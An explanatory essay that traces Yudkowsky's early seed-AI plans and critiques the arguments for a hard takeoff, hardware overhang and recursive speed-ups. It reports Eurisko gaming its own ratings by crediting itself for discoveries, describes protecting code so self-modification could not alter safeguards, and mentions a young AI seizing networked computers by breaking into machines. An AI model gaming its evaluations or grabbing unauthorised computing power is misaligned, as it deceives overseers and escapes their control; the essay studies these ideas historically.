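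Lenat acknowledged that many of Eurisko's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules of the game. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough.

By his own account, Lenat gave Eurisko a lot of help. He added 146 concepts by hand for this game. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and every morning he removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone. The tournaments therefore measured how well Lenat and Eurisko designed fleets together, but not how fast Eurisko could improve without him.

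Yudkowsky valued EURISKO because it had done things that no human had done, in fields from games to chip design. He also considered it the only attempt so far at an actual mind, since other successful programs had captured only single aspects of thinking. He found this "oddly comforting", because it meant that there was no long history of failed attempts. In *EURISKO article obtained* (December 1999), he called it the "current record holder in seed AI" and said it had held the record since 1982. If it had held the record for 17 years, either nobody had seriously tried to beat it or its methods were hard to extend.

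### Why Eurisko's gains ran out

Eurisko could modify its own code, and the results are the best evidence on self-modification available to Yudkowsky. Lisp, the language Eurisko ran on, has two tests for sameness. EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory and is fast. EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents and can be slower. Eurisko found that EQ is a special case of EQUAL and began to replace one with the other in its own program. Lenat reports that most of the replacements of EQUAL by EQ were "downright bugs", most of those in the other direction were useless, and a few were improvements. Eurisko's changes to the code that controlled its overall operation always produced bugs.

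One of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly reached an undeserved rating, nearly the highest possible. Lenat found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He eventually had to prevent the program from modifying a small part of the system, because its rules could otherwise have altered any safeguard.

Lenat blamed the failed changes mainly on how the program stored its knowledge. In early versions a heuristic had two parts, a condition and an action, and each could run to more than a page of code. Changing such a block nearly always broke it. Over several years he divided the blocks into small labelled pieces, which cut the average length from 60 lines to 3. After that, changes often produced useful new heuristics. But new heuristics also needed new kinds of labels, about one for every seven heuristics, and without them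 the program would eventually have got stuck again. Flare's annotations would have provided such labels, but the AI would still have needed another way to decide which new ones to invent.

A second explanation comes from Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko. Haase (1987) argued in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program can continue only if it can use the concepts it forms to build further ones. In his clearest example of failure, one of AM's rules turned lists of equal length into identical rows of marks, so any list of five things became the same five marks. This gave AM something like the idea of number. But the marks had no structure left for the rule to work on, so the rule was useful only once, much like the compiler's optimizations. The example shows how a program can produce an important new idea and be unable to build on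 it, but it does not show that Eurisko stopped for this reason.

Lenat later wrote in *When Will Machines Learn?* that the main bottleneck was the lack of a large store of common-sense facts, which he was trying to build in Cyc. Yudkowsky had already rejected this view in his debate with Hanson.

The published evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Lenat reports that in mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and produced 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. These are totals, so they do not show whether discoveries came faster or slower as the heuristics accumulated. Yudkowsky had read Lenat's article but could not check this because he had not managed to see the source code. Lenat kept the code private, and it was found in public archives only in November 2023, according to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM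 and EURISKO*. The copy in seveno4's *EURISKO* runs on current computers, so anyone can repeat the experiments.

### Target dates and guesses

Yudkowsky announced the plan with a target date of 2010, and in the document he said that 2005 would be better. These dates were goals rather than forecasts. He estimated that, at the rate of progress at the time, AI would arrive around 2020 and nanotechnology around 2010 or earlier. He wanted seed AI to come first because he feared that people would use nanotechnology in a war that could destroy humanity.

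Yudkowsky called all his development times "wild guesses" and thought they were more likely to be too short than too long. He hoped to release a basic version of Flare within six months to a year. He expected Aicore One to do something impressive after two or three years and not to have many users for at least four. Finishing the project by 2010 would then leave six years for everything else, a figure he reached by subtraction, without estimating how long the steps would take. He considered it pointless to schedule anything after the first versions of Flare and Aicore.

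### The change of strategy in 2000

The plan for an industry did not last long. In a note added between July 2000 and April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the new Singularity Institute no longer planned to develop its AI as open source, and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI, and three stages of that AI would replace the whole technical timeline.

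Yudkowsky's reason was that he now understood seed AI better, as he had explained in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He wrote that this understanding "may make it possible" to build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. He did not say how many fewer, and he based the claim on a theory rather than on a program that had done better than expected. The theory was also unfinished. When he published the paper in May 2000, he described the available sections as complete but expected to add considerably more. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

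The change removed the resource that the first plan was designed to create. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had written that every earlier step existed only to build the largest possible base of support for Elisson, including a huge pool of programmers with years of experience in self-modifying code. The private team would have to work without those programmers and also supply the spark of creativity.

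## The 2001 design and its stages of self-modification

*The Plan to Singularity* did not explain the "spark of creativity" and left the private team to find it. In 2001 and 2002, Yudkowsky expected creativity to come from a complete mind with many parts working together, even if every part was crude at first.

The evidence for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which described those parts, is indirect and comes mainly from the August 2001 message *Milestones for GISAI*, *Creating Friendly AI* and the 2002 paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also quotes a passage about the project's purpose, apparently from the 2001 design itself. Once the AI surpassed human ability, it was to create a "Transition Guide", which would develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through the Singularity.

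### The five layers

In April 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a mailing-list correspondent, complained that the previous design gave only vague hints about whether language is the material of intelligence or a by-product of it. Yudkowsky replied that he was glad to be out of that old debate. He described a mind as a stack of layers, each built from the one below. With the name that the 2002 paper gives to the top layer, they are:

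- *Code*, the program text.
- *Sensory modalities*, systems for perceiving and imagining one kind of thing, as human vision does for objects. For the AI they were to include a codic modality, the new name for the codic cortex of 1998.
- *Concepts*, categories such as "green" or "three".
- *Thoughts*, structures of concepts.
- *Deliberation*, sequences of thoughts that work on a problem.

His example was the phrase "green hotdog". The concept "hotdog" first puts a picture in the mind's visual workspace, and then "green" changes the picture's colour. Yudkowsky thought that the finished picture was the most valuable part of this process. Earlier AI programs had stored "hotdog" as a bare token with links to other tokens. Such a program could record that a hotdog is food and deduce that people eat it. But it would make the same deductions if someone replaced every word in it with an arbitrary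 number, because the words were linked only to each other.

Programmers could not avoid the problem by writing the upper layers directly. According to *What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list message from May 2000, upper layers that people write as code are never flexible. The message returns to the example of Kasparov, who has no brain area for chess but formed powerful concepts about it on top of his visual cortex, while Deep Blue had to search through enormous numbers of moves.

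In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that a general intelligence needed senses. He noted that researchers had tried to do without them and failed, but admitted that this proved very little, since they had also failed with programs that could not recognise faces or walk on two legs. His case depended on a theory of what the senses do for human thinking, which nobody had yet tried out in a machine.

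Yudkowsky also denied that intelligence had a single principle that researchers could discover and program. He compared its parts to organs. A heart does not help an animal catch prey as directly as sharp teeth do, but the animal cannot function without one. Evolution has trouble producing such systems because the parts are of little use until all of them are present. If five genes for the parts of an eye each occurred independently in 20 percent of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. A human designer can plan ahead and add all five parts at once. He therefore thought that an AI could begin with a complete set of primitive parts that formed a working but "imbecilic" mind.

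### Forming the concept "three"

*Milestones for GISAI* sets out how the team would get such a mind to work. The programmers would first make each part run separately, then make all the parts together produce one "choreographed" thought, which they would choose and prepare in advance. Yudkowsky insisted that the machinery be general and the demonstration not be rigged, although people would have to work hard to get that particular thought out of it.

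The team would then work on concepts, with three billiard balls as the example. The programmers would write the concept "three" by hand, using a method that Yudkowsky said *General Intelligence and Seed AI* described. The method combined a remembered example with what he called a unique correspondence operation. Presumably the AI would recall an image of three balls and pair each remembered ball with one in front of it. If no ball was left over on either side, there were three. The AI also had to be able to use the concept in reverse, by applying it to a mental image, as with "green" and the hotdog.

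The next step was to describe three sets of four balls and recognise the same quantity in other ways, such as by counting. Once "three" and "four" were available, the programmers would write the concept "number" by hand.

The programmers would then delete the concept "three" and try to get the AI to form it again. At first they would guide every step. Later they would put the AI in a simple simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful, and leave it to form "three billiard balls" and then "three". The final goal was for the AI to form the concept "number" without help, which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.

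This approach might avoid the dead end that Haase had found in Lenat's AM, whose concept of number left it nothing to build on. Yudkowsky's "three" would stay connected to images, so the AI could use it when thinking about sets of balls or moves in a game. The concept would therefore remain usable, but the AI would still have to find the next useful one.

The programmers would work on thoughts at the same time, starting with fixed patterns that had a few blanks, something like "put X next to Y". With enough patterns, the AI could form simple plans and descriptions, which Yudkowsky compared to the sentences in a child's first reading book. Eventually it would no longer need the patterns and could combine concepts as freely as a speaker combines words in a grammatical sentence.

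Deliberation required a mental image to trigger a suitable thought, which would change the image and so trigger another thought. Yudkowsky expected real sequences of thoughts to come before free combination, and both to come before even a hand-written concept of number.

### Where creativity was to come from

Yudkowsky also guessed how intelligent the AI would be at various points. Once the AI had hand-written concepts and a good supply of patterns, its thoughts could begin to replace small pieces of ordinary program code. If it also had the concept of number, those thoughts would be "a little intelligent". Once it could also combine concepts freely, he expected "serious intelligence and occasional creativity".

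Yudkowsky came closest to explaining the missing spark in the message when he said that creativity would appear once the AI no longer depended on patterns that people had written. But combining concepts freely produces far more useless thoughts than useful ones. An AI with only 100 concepts that used three in each thought could form a million different thoughts and 10<sup>60</sup> different sequences of ten thoughts. It would need a very good way of choosing the next thought. Yudkowsky listed this choice among the things to build, but he only asserted that creativity would appear, because he did not explain in the message how the AI would learn to choose well.

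### The three stages

The work on concepts, thoughts and deliberation belonged to the first of three stages.

| Stage | What people do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching general intelligence | Program the parts, write the first concepts and build simple worlds for the AI to learn in | Adjusts its own rules of thumb without understanding them |
| Using general intelligence for self-modification | Fill in the AI's abilities and complete the structure of its goals | Learns to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code |
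| Raising skills to human level | Teach the AI, answer its questions and perhaps add hardware | Learns about design and thinking, and goes on improving itself |

#### Unintelligent self-modification

While people built the thinking parts, a process in the style of Eurisko would run in the background without deliberate thought, using heuristics to improve other heuristics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky explained why a young AI would have to work this way. Suppose the AI has 1,000 units of computing power for a problem, and testing each change takes 10. It could use 990 units to devise one change, 90 units each to devise ten, or 10 units each to devise fifty, or it could test a hundred blind changes.

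The best choice depends on how much thinking improves a change. An AI that thinks badly gains little from using 990 units on one idea, so it has to try many changes and keep what works. As it becomes more intelligent, a few careful tries should do better. Yudkowsky concluded that near-blind trial and error was a tool for "infant AIs", and that a mature AI would use it, if at all, on nothing larger than a sorting routine. He gave no success rates, so the argument shows that the AI should change its method at some point, but not when.

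He also pointed out that trial and error preserves only what the tests measure. If programmers bred AIs for skill at chess, each generation would lose more of the abilities that chess did not require. An unintelligent background process would probably need the kind of daily supervision that Lenat gave Eurisko.

Yudkowsky complained that by 2002 the AI programs that followed Eurisko had made almost no use of self-modifying heuristics, even as a tool for tuning other software. He guessed that this was because Eurisko's code was not public and its design was too complicated for anyone to rebuild in an afternoon.

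#### The drop into machine code

In the second stage the AI would use its general intelligence to understand and change its own design. Yudkowsky's reason, given in the 2002 paper, was that an AI would have some general intelligence from early on, and even a primitive form of it would be "a tool" for building the rest. Most of the human brain, by contrast, evolved before general intelligence existed to help design it. The AI's self-improvement would be weak at first, because a very limited mind is useful to its programmers only for jobs that it does better than they or their existing software do.

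The stage was to end with what Yudkowsky called the "drop into machine code". Until then the AI would run as a program in Flare, which he still considered necessary in August 2001. Afterward it would run on machine code it had written itself. The translation alone would speed it up only once, as with the self-optimizing compiler. Further gains would have to come from the AI's new understanding of the design.

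The first two stages would overlap, since the team would start on deliberate self-modification before all the parts of deliberation were in place.

#### Teaching instead of programming

After the drop, Yudkowsky expected people to do more teaching than programming. They would pass on whatever they knew or the AI asked about, and try to raise its grasp of design, thinking and "philosophy" to human level. More computing hardware could supplement or replace this effort. He thought this stage would probably go faster than the other two, even if it took more human effort in total, because people could help in high-level terms instead of writing code.

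That is a reason to expect each lesson to take less work, but it doesn't show how many lessons an AI would need before it could design minds as well as a person, or why it would then continue beyond its teachers. *Creating Friendly AI* suggests one way to keep the process going. In a "wisdom tournament", the AI would solve a problem and then solve it again with some of its knowledge or abilities switched off, to find more general methods. Yudkowsky wrote that "my intuition says" such exercises would prevent the cycle of improvement from petering out. That intuition did not answer Hanson's 1998 question about why the gains should not peter out.

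### What counts as a hard takeoff

In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as a climb in ability that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. He stressed that the term did not refer to the moment an AI begins to modify its own code or completes the drop into machine code. A takeoff might begin at one of those points, but that was a separate prediction.

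The definition requires an AI to pass human ability without help but sets no time limit, so an AI that took thirty years could meet it. Constant help from programmers would rule out an AI that took only a week. Seven weeks earlier, *Creating Friendly AI* had linked the term with a climb of "weeks or hours", which made it easy to treat speed as part of the meaning. It would also be hard to tell that a takeoff had begun, because a climb that is going to halt just below human level looks the same, until it halts, as one that will continue.

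Yudkowsky recommended different assumptions about the starting point for different purposes. He had explained the reason in *Creating Friendly AI* with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll. A cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks. For AI, he suggested the following:

- Someone who wants a cautious forecast of progress should assume that human-style intelligence arrives only in the last stage, after a great deal of work.
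- Someone who is responsible for safety should assume that a hard takeoff could begin in either of the first two stages, even while self-modification is still unintelligent.
- Someone who simply wants the likeliest answer should expect it after the AI has human-style intelligence but well before it is equal to a human.

"Human-style" refers to the kind of thinking and "human-equivalent" to how good it is. A child who can plan and reason about numbers thinks in a human style but is not as capable as an engineer. Yudkowsky's best guess was therefore that an AI could start improving itself without help while people were still better designers than it. In the message, he supported this only by remarking that AIs have many advantages that humans lack. He had made a similar forecast in 1998.

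He then wrote that he knew how to do many things that "should be *sufficient*" for a hard takeoff but did not know whether they were necessary. Even if people could not think without some ability that his AI lacked, he could not conclude that the AI was safe until it gained that ability, because it might compensate in some other way.

The admission supports the engineer's caution, because a team that does not know what a takeoff requires cannot rule one out. It also means that nobody could use the design to predict when a takeoff would happen. Yudkowsky's claim that his list was sufficient was bolder, because he had not tested it and the hardest item on the list included an AI that formed the concept "number" for itself.

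He wanted the work on Friendliness finished before a takeoff began. If it wasn't finished, the AI should at least be ready for a "controlled ascent", in which it would slow down and wait for its programmers. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a simple version for a program like Eurisko. Suppose the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. A counter checks the total after every improvement, and if the program makes 50,000 within 24 hours, it stops trying to improve itself and alerts the programmers. If it still makes another 1,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

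Yudkowsky acknowledged that this counter would miss a takeoff consisting of a few very good improvements, and that a sudden burst might die out almost at once. The counter measures how often the program changes itself, which can rise a great deal while the program becomes only slightly more capable.

### How goals were to survive rewriting

An AI that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its goals and any rule against changing them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky therefore argued that nobody could force a mature seed AI to remain benevolent, so it would have to want to.

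He thought this could work because the AI would judge every change by its current goals. Suppose an AI wants people to be healthy and considers deleting that goal. It predicts that a later version without the goal would do less for people's health. That is a bad result by its current goals, so it keeps the goal even though it could delete it.

The same process would remove anything that had no good reason behind it. If a programmer wrote in a rule that the sky is green, a young AI would believe it, but a more mature one would notice the conflict with what it saw and correct the rule. But a fast sorting routine would last, because the AI would have chosen it anyway. If someone replaced it with a slower one, the AI would switch back, and if someone deleted both the routine and the AI's memory of it, the AI would eventually write the best replacement it could.

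Yudkowsky wanted safeguards to be as durable as the sorting routine. One example was a rule that the AI must never hide its thoughts from the programmers. If the AI lost this rule, it would invent it again, as long as it understood that it might have faults and that the programmers could correct them only if they could see them.

The comparison is limited because two sorting routines can be timed to see which is faster, but no similar test exists for benevolence. An AI whose goals were slightly wrong would protect them by the same reasoning as one whose goals were right. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its programmers' description of its goals as evidence about what those goals ought to be. It could then find errors in its goals, just as it had found the error about the sky. This would help only if the programmers built such a goal system before the AI began to defend the goals it already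 had.

The argument also requires the AI to predict the effects of its own changes, which Eurisko could not do. One of its heuristics was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed. By luck, that heuristic was among the first the program removed. Lenat had protected a small part of the code from modification, and Yudkowsky thought the same approach would probably work for any AI in its early stages.

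Yudkowsky preferred a ban that a young seed AI would understand. The programmers would tell it that changes to its goal system were probably very harmful, and it would avoid them for that reason. It could relax the ban as it became better at predicting the effects of a particular change. This argument assumes that the AI's ability to predict keeps up with its ability to rewrite itself. An AI that became a skilled programmer before it could foresee the effects of its work might damage its goals by accident. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this in August 2001, when he required the structure of the goal system to be complete before the drop into machine code.

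### The division of effort and the lack of a test

Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort in a reply to Simon McClenahan, a correspondent who saw Friendliness and "Seediness" as separate applications that programmers would add to a general AI. Yudkowsky described a seed AI as a general AI plus self-improvement plus Friendliness. By his estimate, a team that had already built a general AI would need only 25 percent more effort to turn it into a Friendly seed AI.

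He guessed at shares of the work and did not say how much work there was in total. The largest share was a problem that AI researchers had been trying to solve since the 1950s. Judging by these figures, he probably did not expect the Eurisko-style background process to spare people much of the early work.

In July 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that coding the AI would demand "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and that the problem would grow as they tried to solve it. The programmers would therefore first have to supply the creativity that he wanted in the program.

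In 2001 the Institute's work was still theoretical. In an April announcement published by Foresight Institute, it said that it "currently analyzes" seed AI. In August, the simplest test Yudkowsky named for the design was teaching the AI to play tic-tac-toe. The interesting result would have been an AI that learned the game using its own concepts and thoughts. Winning alone would have proved nothing, because an ordinary program can play perfectly by checking all 255,168 possible games. Yudkowsky guessed that this kind of learning might be possible with hand-written concepts and a few patterns, or that the AI might first have to form a concept such as "three billiard balls" for itself. He did not report that any program had reached even the first milestone, at which the parts work separately.

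## 2001: more hardware and faster serial thinking

Two of the advantages that Yudkowsky listed for AIs in *Creating Friendly AI*, more computing hardware and faster transistors, did not depend on the programmers' design. In the sentence that lists them, he claimed without figures or argument that they would help take AIs quickly past human level. He and the Institute gave their reasons in other passages and texts, written between 1996 and about 2002.

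More hardware lets a computer do more things at once, while greater serial speed makes it faster at steps that must follow one another. Ten cooks can peel a sack of potatoes in a tenth of the time one cook needs, but they cannot bake a loaf that much faster.

### Finding a large enough computer

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky considered three cases for when Elisson, his planned seed AI, looked ready to pass human level. The proposed Institute might already own a large enough computer, or it might have to rent one for a few days, at a cost of "a couple of million bucks". If no such computer existed, the team would continue its research and try again when a much better supercomputer came out. He assumed for the sake of discussion that the team would find one. He had once wanted to run the program across the Internet but gave up the idea, largely because he expected opposition from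 the public or the government.

According to Yudkowsky's figures from March 2001, a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and this number doubled every couple of years. The largest parallel machines were improving faster, and IBM planned one called Blue Gene that would reach 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 2005. Yudkowsky thought the total power of all networked computers was growing faster still, perhaps doubling every nine months, though he noted that nobody knew how many computers were online.

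Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need either, and he thought it depended on how clever the researchers were. He thought the intelligence needed to create an AI was far above human level but would fall slowly as computers improved, until the best project of the time could meet it. More powerful computers would therefore bring an earlier and faster takeoff, possibly from a less intelligent seed.

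On this view, if researchers lack understanding rather than hardware, computers go on improving while researchers look for the right design, and the first AI that works has computing power to spare. But the same view also gives a reason to expect a small surplus, because if researchers can make up for poor understanding with more hardware, the first to succeed will probably be using as much of it as they can afford.

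The Institute made a bolder claim in an introductory page, *What is the Singularity?* (2010). The date comes from a blog's copy, but the page mentions *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* and 2 GHz chips, so the Institute probably wrote it in 2002 or soon after. Some forecasters expected the decisive moment to come a few years after the first human-level AI, once ordinary progress in chips had made that AI two or four times faster. The Institute objected that someone might first buy, rent or informally absorb a large share of the Internet's computing power, which could be hundreds or thousands of times what the original AI had used.

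"Less formally" presumably means breaking into other people's machines. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky listed film clichés about AI and marked a few as fairly realistic, including a newborn AI that takes over the world's computer network in five minutes. He thought this plausible because people are bad at network security. The early texts therefore explain how spare computing power might exist and how an AI might get hold of it, since a program, unlike a brain, can run on any suitable machine. They give no argument for the factor of hundreds or thousands.

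Writers in the 2010s commonly called such a reserve a "hardware overhang" or "computing overhang", but the idea is older. Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people could make do with weaker hardware if they accepted an artificial mind that was "literally slow". He thought it more likely that the software would take many false starts, and that computers would be well ahead of the brain by the time the software worked. Yudkowsky's 1998 example of a clumsily written seed AI is another version of the idea, but there the AI creates the surplus by becoming more efficient, while on the Institute's page it finds the surplus elsewhere.

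An AI that has to pay for its hardware would grow more slowly. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* describes one that earns money by accounting and buys better equipment every year. Its growth combines the general improvement in computers with its own tiny contribution, and building its own hardware would make sense only when it could match the progress of the whole industry. The post also describes a less reassuring case, in which the price of labour starts to fall as fast as the price of computers once a human-level AI costs less than a human worker.

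A surplus of hardware also provides only one gain, however large. Once an AI has taken every available machine, it has to wait for factories to make more, unless it used the first gain to improve itself. The later post *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the similar example of a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. His yearly income rises once, by $500, and then stays the same.

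### What the extra power would buy

Suppose an AI thinks at human speed on 100 chips and then gets 100,000 chips. At best, it could use them in one of the following ways.

| Use of the extra chips | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the same mind faster | One mind at 1,000 times human speed |
| Run more copies | 1,000 minds at human speed |
| Enlarge the mind | One mind at human speed, with 1,000 times as much computation behind every thought |
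| Divide the gain | Ten minds, each ten times as large and ten times as fast |

The AI cannot have the first three results together, because each uses the whole surplus. A mind a thousand times faster and a thousand times larger would need a million times the hardware.

The Institute wrote that speeding up a whole mind does not make it smarter, but that adding power to the processes underlying intelligence is "a different matter". In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called the latter "overpower", citing Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov through sheer computing power as evidence. He asked readers to imagine a similar boost to the basic processes of human thought. In the earlier plan, he had expected an AI to benefit from extra hardware even more than Deep Blue did, because it would choose more intelligently what to search.

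This is an argument by analogy, and progress in computer chess has also been measured. Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a graph of computer chess ratings from the 1980s onward. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and the programs' efficiency both grew exponentially.

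If every tenfold increase in computing power adds 100 points, for example, a thousandfold increase adds 300, and the stronger program wins about 85 percent of its games against the weaker one. Each further 100 points requires ten times as much hardware as the last. Steady gains still took chess programs past every human player, so the graph is evidence against an explosion in ability but not against machines that eventually far surpass people.

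The Institute's comparison of humans with chimpanzees does little to support the argument for more hardware. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, with six times the prefrontal cortex. The Institute used these figures to show that smarter minds had not required thousandfold increases in size or speed. It admitted that nobody knew whether simply adding computing power to a human brain would make it smarter.

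Much later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's central question was how much a mind would improve from investing in more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thinking, if the improved mind then made the next investment. In 2001 he had no estimate of how much any of the three would help.

### Transistors and neurons

The Institute concluded that it should be physically possible to speed up thinking at least a millionfold. It compared most neurons, which can fire at most 200 times a second, with chips of the time, which ran at about 2 GHz (2 billion ticks a second), ten million times faster. It also compared nerve signals, which travel at up to 150 metres a second, with light, which is two million times faster. A mind sped up a millionfold would experience a year in 31 seconds, and the length of time from Socrates to the present in under 22 hours.

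The Institute called speed "comparatively unimportant" next to better intelligence, but mentioned it because the difference in speed was so large. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky quoted a similar remark from *General Intelligence and Seed AI* that existing programs never got bored, made no careless mistakes and ran much faster than "our 200 Hz neurons permit", but that these advantages had "nothing to do with intelligence".

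The ratio of clock ticks to neuron firings does not determine how fast a mind would run. A 1 GHz chip ticks 5 million times for every firing of a neuron at its top rate. But suppose, as a round number, that a mind needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations for each second of its own experience. A chip that performs 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second would take 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, to produce one second of thought. With a million such chips and no losses, the mind would run ten times faster than a person. A millionfold speed-up would take 100 billion chips, about one for every neuron in the brain.

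The brain performs each step slowly but performs an enormous number of steps at once. The Institute recognised this, writing that anyone who had to program 200 Hz processors would also need "massive parallelism". A computer has to make up for the brain's parallelism before its higher clock speed results in faster thought.

The figure of 10<sup>14</sup> operations is very uncertain. According to a report published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, it is plausible that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second are enough to match what the brain does. At the lower figure, the million chips would run a mind at 100 times human speed, and at the higher one, at a hundredth of human speed. In 1996 Yudkowsky had used 10<sup>17</sup>, and on that estimate even the planned Blue Gene would have needed 100 seconds for each second of thought. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in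 FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup>.

The Institute argued from the speed of electronic parts that very fast minds were physically possible, but not that the first AI would be one. It also expected chip speeds to keep rising exponentially, but they levelled off within a few years, and ordinary processors still run at only a few gigahertz. Manufacturers have since increased computing power mainly by making more processors work at once.

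### Processors that wait for one another

Extra processors help only with work that a program can divide among them. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 95 minutes of that work can be divided while the other 5 must be done in sequence. A thousand processors finish the divisible part in under 6 seconds, but the job still takes a little over 5 minutes. That is about 20 times faster, not 1,000 times, and a million processors would hardly improve on it.

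Serial speed has no such limit. If every processor runs ten times faster, the whole job finishes in a tenth of the time, including the steps that can't run in parallel. Faster transistors are therefore a separate advantage from more transistors.

Yudkowsky knew about the problem. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he hoped that a Flare program that could not run a hundred times faster on a hundred processors might at least run ten times faster. If the speedup fell short only because some steps were not divided among the processors, about 9 percent of the program's work would be serial, and no number of processors could make it more than 11 times faster.

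A mind might do better than the program in either example. Neurons fire at most 200 times a second, so a one-second thought can contain only a few hundred firings in succession. The brain must do everything else in parallel, so a machine that worked the same way could divide most of the work of a single thought among processors. A long chain of reasoning is harder to divide because each thought depends on the one before.

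The parts also have to exchange results. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* suggests that communication is a bottleneck for the brain, because the brain spends substantial resources on it and it tends to limit large computers with similar tasks. Communication between separate processors uses a lot of resources, and AI Impacts expects it to become a very large bottleneck as artificial neural networks grow.

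At a millionfold speed-up, the speed of light limits the size of the machine. A signal on the brain's fastest fibres crosses 15 centimetres in a thousandth of a second. In a mind a million times faster, the same signal would have to cross in a billionth of a second, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. The whole machine would therefore have to be roughly as compact as a brain. If its chips filled a hall 30 metres long, signals could cross it at most 10,000 times as often as they cross a brain. A design that worked differently from a brain and needed fewer long-distance exchanges could avoid part of this limit.

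### The halving series of 1996

Yudkowsky made his most dramatic argument about speed several years before he designed a seed AI. In November 1996, Hanson objected on the Extropians list that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky answered on 16 November that smartness was unnecessary and that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, though people often use the term loosely for growth in computing power.

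Two days later, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he announced *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that contained the argument. Its opening survives in Papworth's (2005) blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years, and Yudkowsky took this to mean two years of work as the researchers experience it. When human-level AIs do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months.

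The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... converges to 4, so computing speed would in theory be infinite after four years. The arithmetic is correct, and unlike Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, this one does not require the AIs to become more intelligent.

The sum depends on several assumptions, however:

- Every doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before.
- Thinking is the only part of research that takes time, so nobody waits for experiments or factories.
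- The AIs move to the new computers immediately and think faster in exact proportion, which means either that serial speed doubles or that the AIs can divide all their work.
- No physical limit stops the process.

The second assumption fails most obviously. In the series, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. The AIs would have to design, manufacture, test and move onto a new generation of computers in those two minutes.

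A few variations, again with invented numbers, show how much the other assumptions matter.

| Assumption | First three doublings, in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The original series | 2, 1, 0.5 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Each doubling needs twice as much | 2, 2, 2 | A doubling every two years, as before |
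| Each doubling needs 2.5 times as much | 2, 2.5, 3.125 | Progress slows down |
| Each doubling includes a fixed wait of 0.2 years | 2, 1.1, 0.65 | About 1,000 times faster after 5.6 years, then a doubling every 2.4 months |

In the last row, factories and experiments take up only a tenth of the first doubling. As the AIs do the rest of the work faster and faster, waiting for factories and experiments eventually takes up almost all the time. This is Amdahl's law again, with the outside world as the serial step. Growth no longer becomes infinite, but it is still much faster than anything the computer industry has achieved, so the wait weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The third and fourth rows, which represent Hanson's original objection, are more damaging.

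*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a note from 1999, uses equations to distinguish exponential growth from growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Knowledge *W* grows at a rate that depends on computing speed *V*, which in turn depends on *W*. Growth is exponential if *V* equals *W*, but knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time if *V* equals *W*<sup>2</sup>. The 1996 series follows the second pattern because faster computers speed up the AIs' thinking, which speeds up the next improvement. If computing speed rose smoothly instead of in jumps, it would become infinite after about 2.9 years.

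Hanson replied to Yudkowsky on 17 November that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the claim of a doubling every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument. The next day Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, explained that Moore's law concerned the computer power available at a given cost, which doubled every 18 months. That kind of progress gives an AI more hardware for the same money but does not necessarily make any one chain of steps faster.

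Eugene Leitl denied that steady doubling was continuing. He wrote that processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory, and that ever larger programs used up any speed gained. A home computer he had owned two generations earlier started in about a second, and he found its successor less useful for quick experiments.

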